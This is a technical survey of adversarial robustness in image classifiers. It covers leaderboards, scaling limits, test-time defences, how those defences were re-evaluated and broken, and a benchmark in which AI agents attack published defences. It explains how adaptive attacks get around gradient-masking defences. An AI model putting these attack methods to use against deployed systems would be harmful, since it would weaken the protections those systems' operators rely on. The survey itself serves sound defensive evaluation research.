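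| Dataset | Smallest distance from test to training set | Smallest distance within the training set | Usual $\ell_\infty$ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

In every dataset, the classes are more than twice the perturbation budget apart. The distances for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images.

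If any two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a perfectly accurate classifier can withstand every change up to $r$. One such classifier measures the distance from an input to the set of all images in each class and returns the nearest class. On CIFAR-10, an unmodified cat image is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 0.212 from every other class. After a change of 0.031, it is at most 0.031 from the cat class and at least 0.181 from every other class, so the answer stays the same. This classifier's scores also change gradually as the input changes, a property called local Lipschitzness.

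This classifier needs every image that could belong to each class, but a developer has only a sample. A new photograph of a cat may be closer to a dog in the training set than to any cat in it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured distances in finite datasets, so other images from different classes could be closer together. They expect such images to be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

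The result of Yang and colleagues is consistent with the theorem by Tsipras and colleagues that robustness and accuracy inherently conflict in some tasks. In the task used for the theorem, the conflict arises because the two classes overlap, since the weak features can take any value and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. Yang and colleagues show that standard image datasets lack this overlap, so a classifier that is both robust and accurate on these images exists.

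Even when such a classifier exists, it may be impossible to learn from a limited sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for another artificial family of tasks. Each task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a simple learning method always finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy. Yet for every learning method, the average robust accuracy over the tasks and training samples is below 51%.

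Yang and colleagues' own networks also fell far short of the ideal. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 produced a network that was both accurate and robust on its training images, but much less so on test images. Its clean accuracy was 99.84% on training images and 83.51% on test images, while its accuracy under ten steps of PGD was about 93% and 43.51%, respectively.

Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, narrowed this gap. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of TRADES from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, it also helped TRADES, but with ordinary adversarial training it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered accuracy under attack by 0.4 points.

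### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which classifies an image by a vote over many noisy copies, provides a certificate whose cost in clean accuracy follows directly from how it works. If the most likely class has a probability of at least $p_A$ under Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and every other class has at most $p_B$, no change with an $\ell_2$ length below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

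can alter the answer. With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the two values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is about 0.32. When $p_B=1-p_A$, as here, the formula simplifies to the $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ given earlier.

The radius comes from the worst case. A change of length $r$ shifts the centre of the noise by $r$. This reduces the leading class's share most when a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift separates that class from the rest, in which case the share falls from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$. By the same reasoning, another class's share can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+r/\sigma)$. In the example, both reach 50% at $r=0.32$. The proof requires no assumptions about the underlying network, so it works for networks too large for other certificates.

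The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 has a typical length of $0.25\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 13.9$, about 43 times the certified radius of 0.32. The classifier has to recognise the image through this noise even when nobody is attacking, so developers usually train it on noisy images.

A one-dimensional example shows how smoothing causes errors on clean inputs. Suppose class A covers the values from −0.2 to 0.2, class B covers all others, and the original classifier makes no mistakes. With $\sigma=0.25$, the smoothed classifier predicts A only between about −0.15 and 0.15, because nearer the edges most noisy copies fall into B. If the inputs in class A are evenly spread, it misclassifies about a quarter of them. With $\sigma=0.5$, 69% of noisy copies fall into B even for an input at zero, so the smoothed classifier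 never predicts A.

Less noise preserves more image detail but limits the radius that can be certified. Certifying the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 that RobustBench uses on CIFAR-10 requires the winning class to get 97.7% of the vote at $\sigma=0.25$, but 84.1% at $\sigma=0.5$. With 10,000 noisy copies and a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, a unanimous vote at $\sigma=0.25$ certifies a radius of at most about 0.80.

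Certificates that don't use noise can also come with low clean accuracy. RobustBench includes one provably robust CIFAR-10 network, with 32.24% certified accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is between those two figures, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

### Unlabelled and generated images

If robust networks fail mainly because they overfit, more training images should improve both clean and robust accuracy. These images do not need human labels. The second term of the TRADES loss uses no labels, and in robust self-training, an ordinary network labels the extra images before the developer trains a robust network on the original and extra images together. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that robust self-training removes the conflict between the two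 accuracies in linear regression without noise. Image classification is much more complex, but networks trained with extra images have also shown less of a conflict there.

The leaderboard allows a comparison of CIFAR-10 networks that all use one design, WideResNet-70-16, a large convolutional network:

| Extra training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
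| Real images from outside CIFAR-10 | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million generated | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Real images from outside CIFAR-10 | 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 50 million from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The two networks from 2020 are the easiest to compare because they come from the same paper. Adding real images raised clean accuracy by 5.8 points and robust accuracy by 8.7 points. The later entries also differ in training method, but the number of generated images alone does not explain the gains from using them, since accuracy was much higher with 50 million images from the newer generator than with 100 million from the older one.

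Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied the mix directly. They used a vision transformer, a type of network that splits an image into patches and learns how they relate, and 50 million generated images. They trained each network for 1,000 epochs and tested it with 40 steps of PGD:

| Share of generated images in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
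|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Both accuracies rose by about 17 points. The network trained only on generated images did almost as well as the one trained on the best mixture of real and generated images, so real images added little once the generator had been trained on them.

With this much data, the weight in TRADES also mattered less. Raising it from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%, but robust accuracy fell slightly, from 71.22% to 70.69%, instead of rising. The steep tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy in the 2019 experiments therefore came partly from limited data. More data would not have removed the kind of conflict in Tsipras and colleagues' task.

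### Whether extra data is outside information

Extra training images change the network but not the check, so using them does not violate the requirement that a check use no outside information. A company choosing a network to deploy can compare the scores without adjusting for the extra images.

The scores can mislead someone who wants to know which training method is better. If a new method uses outside images and the older method it is compared with does not, the extra data alone could add 8.7 points of robust accuracy, as the networks from 2020 show. A fair comparison has to hold the data, network design and amount of training constant.

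It is harder to say whether generated images count as extra data. If the generator learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set, training uses no new photographs. If the generator learned from other photographs, or if a classifier trained on other photographs selected or labelled its output, then outside information enters indirectly. RobustBench's extra-data column marks entries that use only generated images as having no extra data, though a note beside each one gives the number of generated images. Filtering the leaderboard by that column alone would therefore group a network trained with 300 million generated images with one trained only on CIFAR-10.

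Extra training data can invalidate a check if it contains test images. A large collection of photographs from the internet may include copies of pictures in the test set. Training on these copies could inflate both the network's clean accuracy and its robust accuracy. Removing near-copies of test images before training prevents this.

### The leading results in 2026

In April 2026, these networks led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255:

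| Rank | Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse, an added component | 300 million | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 300 million | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
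| 6 | MixedNUTS, a robust network combined with an ordinary one | 50 million | 95.19% | 69.71% |

Under AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse has an accuracy of 75.28%, which is higher than the first entry's. An attack that used BPDA to get gradients through the added component reduced this to 73.10%. RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found, so MeanSparse is second. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack figure and therefore names MeanSparse the most robust network.

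In July 2026, Bunzel noted that the most recent network on the RobustBench leaderboard dated from 2024. The leaderboard also lacked the best result of Wu and colleagues, whose largest vision transformer reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack after 10,000 epochs of training. That clean accuracy is higher than the 94.78% of RobustBench's undefended network. This doesn't show that robustness no longer reduces clean accuracy, because an undefended transformer of the same size, trained on the same images, might do better.

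Progress on harder datasets has been slower. The leading CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench, trained with 50 million generated images, has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues reached 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, where the perturbation budget is only 4/255, Bunzel reports 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy for the top network.

### Scaling and the limit of human performance

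The first and third networks in the table come from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would be enough to solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss on test images, which combined clean and adversarial performance. With perfect generated images, one of them is

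$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E ,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow. The last term, $E$, remains however large they become.

According to the formulas, the previous leading network was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with less than a third as many weights, using the same amount of computation, and raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their largest network took more computation and reached 73.71%. A network trained entirely on generated images had 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.7% robust accuracy.

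They also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect data and unlimited computation. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. Training their largest network took more than $10^{21}$ operations. The estimate assumes existing training methods and extrapolates far beyond the experiments, so a better method could change it.

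To find out why accuracy might stop short of 100%, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team tried to classify the altered images and got about 64% right on average, roughly a quarter less than on the clean versions. If people would also recognise all 7,371 images the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. Under the same assumption, GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, would have 85.31%.

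Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. One test image of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse after the attack. Changes of 8/255 can therefore alter what a picture shows, which the budget was meant to prevent.

This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that CIFAR-10's classes are well separated. They measured distances between existing images, whereas an attack creates new images in the space between them. If the closest existing image to a new one is a horse, their ideal classifier would still label the new image a horse, even if people no longer see one. A network with 100% robust accuracy on this benchmark would therefore have to label some images differently than people do.

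The human estimate is rough because it rests on three people who worked on the study, and the altered images were not designed to fool them. An attack that targeted human vision directly might lower their accuracy further. The close match between 90.46% and the predicted limit may also be partly a coincidence, since the human figure depends on which network produced the images.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark, which would raise their network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. But they looked for invalid images only among those that had fooled their network, so every removal raised its score. Some of the 7,371 images it classified correctly may also no longer show the labelled object, and an attack on a different network would make different images invalid.

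## 2022 to 2026: newer defences judged by the four requirements

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually lowers clean accuracy. To avoid both problems, many researchers have tried leaving a trained classifier as it is and altering each image just before classifying it. Some of these test-time defences work like an attack in reverse, searching for a change to the image that lowers the loss.

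### The anti-adversary layer

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-adversaries*, proposed a simple version that needs no training. For an image $x$, their layer looks for a change $\gamma$ that makes the classifier more confident in its predicted class $\hat y$. Starting from $\gamma_0=0$, it repeats the step

$$\gamma_{k+1}=\gamma_k-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\gamma_k} L(f(x+\gamma_k),\hat y)\big)$$

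and finally classifies $x+\gamma_K$. Apart from the minus sign and the predicted label, this is the gradient step of PGD. In most of their experiments, Alfarra and colleagues took two steps of 0.15 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. A pixel value can therefore move by 0.3, nearly ten times the attacker's usual budget of 8/255.

They added the layer to a CIFAR-10 network that had undergone a form of adversarial training. Clean accuracy stayed at 88.25%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 60.53% to 79.21%, well above the best network on the leaderboard in 2021. On an undefended network, accuracy under a black-box attack with 10,000 queries rose from 4.8% to 72.7%.

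The toy classifier that answers "yes" when $2x_1-x_2$ is positive shows why these gains are misleading. For the input $(0.3, 0.5)$ the value is 0.1, so the classifier answers "yes". Two steps of the layer move the input to $(0.6, 0.2)$, where the value is 1.0 and the answer is still "yes". For the adversarial example $(0.25, 0.55)$ the value is −0.05, so the classifier answers "no". The layer uses that wrong prediction to choose its direction and moves the input to $(-0.05, 0.85)$, where the value is −0.95 and the classifier is much more confident in the wrong answer.

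The layer therefore keeps the classifier's decision boundary, apart from rare numerical effects. Alfarra and colleagues noted that any image that fools the classifier alone also fools it with the layer. This makes the classifier's own robust accuracy an upper bound for the combined system, not a lower bound as they concluded. Because the layer preserves every answer, the two robust accuracies are equal.

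Their main argument for the layer concerns black-box attackers, whom they consider more realistic. SimBA is a black-box attack that tries one random direction at a time and keeps the steps that help. They prove that if the layer leaves only a fraction $c$ of each step, SimBA needs about $1/c$ times as many queries when the steps are very small. A layer that undoes half of each step would roughly double the number of queries, but it would not remove any adversarial examples.

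*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* confirmed that the layer adds no robustness. The layer makes the classifier so confident almost everywhere that the loss becomes flat. This defeats gradient attacks and Square Attack, which needs the output scores. The evaluators instead used RayS, which needs only the predicted label and reduced accuracy to 66.6% with and without the layer, using 10,000 queries. Adversarial examples made for the bare classifier reduced accuracy to 63.7% in both cases. That figure is probably still too high, since AutoAttack had already reduced the bare classifier's accuracy to 60.53%.

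### Nine test-time defences re-evaluated

The same study tested eight other defences that run an optimisation or another iterative procedure on each input. Some alter the image, and others alter the network's weights or activations. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, except for the defence that corrects activations, which was tested at 2/255.

| What the defence does at test time | Reported | Re-measured | Classifier alone | Time per image |
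|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises confidence in the predicted class (anti-adversary) | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Raises the loss summed over all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Makes differently transformed copies of the image agree | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Restores structure learned from comparing images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Lowers a second network's suspicion of an attack | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
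| Takes one gradient step on a learned objective | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Passes features through a differential equation | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Corrects inner activations | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |

Four of the nine defences made an already robust classifier slightly weaker. The others added little or nothing, except for the generative model, which protected a classifier that had no robustness of its own. The original claim for the defence that corrects activations was 50%, but the evaluators got 34.5% when they tried to reproduce it.

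Several original evaluations used transfer attacks, in which the developers attacked the bare classifier and then tried the resulting images on the defended system. These tests were too weak because AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails to find an adversarial one. If the bare classifier withstands the attack on 54 of 100 images, those 54 reach the defence unaltered and hardly test it. For the differential equation defence, accuracy was 60.9% on AutoAttack's transferred images. It fell to 52.2% when the evaluators transferred the worst image found for every input, even if that image did not fool the bare classifier.

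No single attack worked best against every defence. Against the defence that makes transformed copies agree, the evaluators averaged the gradient over all the intermediate images the purifier produced, to push the whole sequence towards a wrong class. They recommend comparing each defence with the same classifier undefended, under several black-box attacks, including at least one that uses only predicted labels.

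### Counter-samples

*Counter-Samples* (Bokobza and Mirsky, 2024) uses a similar search to defend against black-box attackers. The system adds Gaussian noise to each query, then takes ten gradient steps towards the predicted class. The attacker receives the scores for this "counter-sample" instead of those for the submitted image, which misleads them about which changes help.

They tested ten untargeted attacks with 10,000 queries each and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. The table shows how often four of the attacks failed to change the label of a correctly classified CIFAR-10 image. The last two attacks use only the predicted label.

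| Attack | No defence | Gaussian noise only | Counter-samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 0.1% | 76.4% |
| Square Attack | 0% | 11.3% | 47.4% |
| SignOPT | 2.4% | 87.3% | 84.8% |
| HopSkipJump | 15.2% | 48.4% | 48.5% |

Clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 91.2%. Noise alone caused the same loss, so the gradient steps appear to cause no further loss. But against attacks that use only labels, the steps protected the system no better than noise alone. Square Attack still made the system misclassify more than half of the images.

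Counter-samples share the anti-adversary layer's basic weakness. Once an image has crossed the boundary, the search reinforces the wrong class. Bokobza and Mirsky acknowledge this and rely on the noise to push weak adversarial examples back across the boundary. They exclude attackers who prepare an example on a similar network and then send it, but they tested attackers who adapt to the defence while sending queries and report that it withstands them.

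A newer defence against the same kind of attacker distorts the scores in a fixed direction. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) tests it with two adaptive attacks and counts the more successful one. An attacker can average away random noise by repeating a query, but averaging does not remove a constant bias, which may explain why expectation over transformation works poorly against the defence. Both attacks still follow the distorted scores, so the tests do not show how the system would fare against an attacker who ignores the scores.

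### Opposite adversarial paths

Yeh and colleagues use the true label, but only while training. From a clean image $x^0$ with label $y$, they compute

$$x^{k}=\Pi\Big(x^{k-1}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(x^{k-1},y)\big)\Big),\qquad k=1,\dots,K,$$

which moves the image further and further from the boundary. They then train a second network $g$ to turn an adversarial version of the image into $x^K$, by minimising $\|g(x_{\text{adv}})-x^K\|_1$. An ordinary purifier would aim for the clean image $x^0$. Yeh and colleagues aim beyond it because a purified image that merely looks clean can still contain enough of the perturbation to cause an error.

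Training $g$ to go one step beyond the clean image raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 85.00% to 88.79%, but these attacks did not take the purifier into account. Under BPDA, which does, accuracy was 47.37% for the ordinary purifier, 56.34% with one extra step and 59.94% with three. The BPDA test used a different classifier, so the drop from 88.79% to 56.34% does not measure exactly how much the weaker attack overestimated robustness. The BPDA results do suggest that the extra step helps somewhat even when the attacker knows about the purifier.

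Yeh and colleagues also combine $g$ with a diffusion model, partly to make adaptive attacks require more computation. This may deter some attackers, but it also makes the defence harder to evaluate. If a tester lacks the computing power to run a strong attack, high measured accuracy is weak evidence of robustness.

### Purification with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies this process to an existing picture. It first mixes the input with Gaussian noise $z$:

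$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,z .$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows, so $t$ controls how much of the image remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier classifies the result. The adversarial change survives if there is too little noise, but too much noise forces the model to generate missing details, which may turn a cat into a dog.

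The generative purifier in the table of nine defences, by Yoon and colleagues, works in a similar way. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, about eight times the attacker's budget for each pixel value. It then takes ten denoising steps, and averages the classifier's probabilities over ten such runs. Accuracy was 69.71% in the original evaluation, which used BPDA to skip the purifier when computing gradients, even though the purifier was differentiable. The re-evaluation used the true gradients, averaged over 200 random runs at each step, and accuracy fell to 33.7%. The attack took only ten steps, so a longer attack might lower accuracy further.

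A generative model, like an auxiliary detector, counts as outside information because it is a second network, and replacing it would change the result without changing the classifier. Yoon and colleagues' classifier was not robust on its own, so all of the measured robustness came from the purifier. The purifier counts as outside information even if both networks were trained on the same photographs, because it has learned what natural images look like, while the classifier has learned only how to tell them apart.

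Attacking a diffusion purifier is hard because the gradient has to pass through a long random chain, and storing every intermediate image takes a lot of memory. Yeh and colleagues describe two later attempts to solve this. In 2023, Lee and Kim attacked a surrogate process, which can have fewer steps than the real one, and showed that this attack could defeat such defences. DiffAttack, by Kang and colleagues in 2024, computes the gradient one segment of the chain at a time. After this work, researchers came to see the early robustness figures for diffusion purifiers as too high.

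Compressing and reconstructing an image can also serve as purification. *Keep It Real* (2025) compares realistic reconstructions to the output of generative purifiers, since both try to return an altered image to the set of natural ones. It tests the defence with adapted versions of PGD, and criticises earlier work that omitted such tests.

### How "Ensemble everything everywhere" works

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to make a classifier robust through its design, using ideas from human vision. People see an object at many distances and with constant small eye movements, while a classifier usually receives one sharp, still picture.

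Their system first makes four copies of a CIFAR-10 image, at 32 × 32, 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels. It adds noise to the copies, shifts them slightly, and makes small changes to their contrast and colour. It then enlarges the smaller copies to full size and stacks all four, so the classifier receives 12 values per pixel position instead of three.

Next, the system uses predictions from many layers of the network instead of only the last. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, the inner layers still contain mostly dog-like features. They train a small linear classifier on each of these layers and combine the predictions.

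The usual way to combine them is to average the logits, but then a single badly fooled layer can outweigh the rest. Their alternative, CrossMax, takes its inspiration from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Suppose that three layers give these logits for a picture of a cat, and that an attack has fooled only layer C:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
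| Layer A | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Layer B | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Layer C | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 2.7 | 8 | 0 |

The average gives "dog". CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit from that layer's row, which leaves (0, −2, −3), (0, −1, −4) and (−19, 0, −20). It then subtracts the highest remaining value in each column. This changes only the "truck" column, which becomes 0, −1 and −17. Finally, it takes the median of each column, which is 0 for "cat" and −1 for "dog" and "truck", so the answer is "cat". The released code uses the third-highest value instead of the median when combining layers of one network.

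Fort and Lakshminarayanan used a ResNet152, a large convolutional network, and reported accuracy under AutoAttack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. Light adversarial training raised this to about 78% and 51%. These results would have exceeded the best on the leaderboard. They also found that attacks on the system produced recognisable images of the target class, whereas attacks on ordinary networks produce what looks like noise. They took this as further evidence of robustness, because they expect a model to be robust if the attacks on it typically make sense to people.

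### The re-evaluation and its correction

In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues found in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the defence masked its gradients. They trained it with the released code and measured 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. A plot of the loss around an image showed large spikes, which mostly disappeared when they switched off the randomness. They also tested the original attack on planted adversarial examples, using Zimmermann and colleagues' 2022 method, and it passed only 60% of the time.

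CrossMax caused much of the remaining difficulty in attacking the defence. It takes each class's final score from whichever layer ranks third, and a small change to the image can change which layer that is. Zhang and colleagues therefore attacked a version that averaged the layers' scores instead, and they averaged the gradient over the random transformations. They then used the resulting images as starting points for an attack on the real defence, and restarted this attack several times.

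The first version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues reported that accuracy fell to 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack had exceeded its limit of 8/255. Each round of PGD stayed within that distance of its starting image, but the next round started from the altered image instead of the original. The total change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and could reach 160/255 after 20. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error. Measuring the distance between each final image and its original would have revealed it.

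After correcting the error in their attack, Zhang and colleagues reported that the defence's accuracy under attack was 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. The error had exaggerated the attack's success, but the corrected attack still removed most of the defence's apparent robustness. AutoAttack had overestimated the defence's accuracy by 51 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on CIFAR-100.

Fort replied that a stronger model, which used all 54 layers of the ResNet152, kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under a correctly bounded adaptive attack. Both results can be right because the two groups tested different models. Fort, the defence's developer, called the figure preliminary, and an independent attack might lower it.

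Fort also argued that the model's answers to some of the successful attacks were not really errors. At a lecture, Fort showed the audience two altered images and a short list of classes. Most people agreed with the model, seeing a road where the original showed a house and a mountain where it showed the sea. This fits Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that changes of 8/255 can alter what a picture shows. But two images are too few to account for a fall of 34 points. Bartoldson and colleagues judged about 28% of their network's failures invalid. If the same share applied here, discounting them would restore only about nine of the 34 points.

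The recognisable images are poor evidence of robustness. Many robust networks produce them, but Zhang and colleagues showed that a network with very little robustness can too.

### The dimension of what a network recognises

Fort later worked with Salvatore and colleagues on a possible explanation for adversarial examples. They studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a given class with a probability above 0.9, which they call the class's perceptual manifold. To sample this set, they start from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises the class's log-probability, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They stop as soon as the probability exceeds 0.9, then start again from new noise.

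From many such samples, they compute the participation ratio:

$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where each $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. If three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 3. If the variances are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is about 1.4. They also use a second estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, which gives a lower bound when there are too few samples.

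The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an undefended CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for natural images of a single class. The second estimate gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. On ImageNet, the ratio exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary network and was about 20 for natural images. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, gave similar results, and the dimension for a string of random letters was about as high as for "a photo of a bedroom".

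Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a large set leaves little room between classes, so any image is close to an input that the network would confidently classify as something else. In a simplified model, they calculate the distance from a random point to an ellipsoid. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds about 1/6 to the expected squared distance, which falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. The smaller figure is still a distance of about 7, whereas an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows a Euclidean change of at most 1.74. The model therefore shows how dimension affects distance, but not why the smallest adversarial changes are so small.

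They tested the idea on 18 networks with different levels of robustness. Networks whose perceptual manifolds had lower dimensions had higher robust accuracy, and images were further from those manifolds. Even in the most robust networks, the manifolds had far higher dimensions than natural images do. In those networks, only the few classes with the lowest dimensions produced samples that began to make sense to people.

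The dimension depends partly on the sampling method. Pure uniform noise has a participation ratio close to 3,072. An undefended network classifies noise as a cat with high confidence after only a small change, so the samples stay near their starting points and remain about as varied as the noise. A robust network requires larger changes, which make the samples more alike. The measure may therefore reflect how much noise must change to be classified with high confidence, which would help explain why it correlates with robustness.

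As a robustness check, it would meet three of the four requirements. It needs no labels or second network, varies only the input and leaves clean accuracy unchanged. But it does not match the threat model, because it starts from noise instead of real images, aims at one class at a time and has no perturbation budget. It cannot show whether a given image is safe, or give an upper or lower bound on robust accuracy.

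Like the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, the dimension also depends on the scale of the logits. Halving a two-class network's logits would double the lead an input needs in the original logits to reach a probability of 0.9, from 2.2 to 4.4. The search would have to go further, and the dimension would probably fall. This may have affected the comparison, since Salvatore and colleagues report that robust networks typically give correctly classified CIFAR-10 images a probability of only 60% to 70%, while many ordinary networks give 95% or more. Adjusting the threshold to each network's usual confidence would make the measure more useful for choosing which networks to test further.

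### Automated re-evaluation

Most re-evaluations require an expert to study the defence and design an attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could do this in *AutoAdvExBench*. They collected 51 implementations of defences from 46 papers and added 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. The agent had to run the defence, make it differentiable, try a single gradient step and then build a full PGD attack. An attack succeeded if it reduced accuracy to less than half of its value on clean inputs.

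The best agent on research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 implementations, or 21%. It got 31 of them to run, made 22 differentiable and found a useful gradient direction for 13. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 simplified defences but only six of the 51 research implementations. Old software was a major obstacle, as no agent broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a programming library.

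For four defences, the results can be compared with those of human experts, but only roughly, because the models tested were not always the same.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Best agent | Best attack by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 85.0% | 2.0% | 0% to 0.16% |
| Anti-adversary layer (two implementations) | 84.9% and 88.5% | 65.3% and 83.7% | 63.7% |
| Yoon and colleagues' generative purifier | 85.3% | 85.5% | 33.7% |
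| Ensemble everything everywhere | 85.2% | 83.7% | 11% |

A failed automated attack was therefore no evidence that a defence worked. The 21% also understates the agents' ability, because the benchmark includes adversarially trained networks whose accuracy no known attack can halve. TRADES, for example, keeps about 53% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is still above half of its clean accuracy (about 43%). These agents date from early 2025, and AI systems have since become much better at long programming tasks. Running an agent cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so developers could easily afford to run one before publishing.

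In November 2026, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* described a way to test how a defence is trained. The tester gives a training image a wrong label, leaves the picture unchanged and uses it as a worst-case probe of the trained network. The audit revealed weaknesses in both adversarially trained and certified networks that standard evaluations had missed. Because it requires training a new network on altered data, it does not hold the weights fixed, and its results apply more to the training method than to a network already in use.

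### The defences compared

The four requirements were written for checks, so applying them to defences takes some interpretation. In the table, a defence uses no outside information if its answers depend only on the classifier, the input and fresh randomness. It treats the input as the variable if it changes inputs but not the classifier's weights. The "untargeted" column shows whether the developers tested or proved robustness to attacks that aim for any wrong answer.

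| Defence | No outside information | Input as variable | No loss of clean accuracy | Untargeted | Survives adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary layer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, adds nothing to the classifier |
| Counter-samples | Yes | Yes | Nearly | Yes, for query attacks | Only in its developers' tests |
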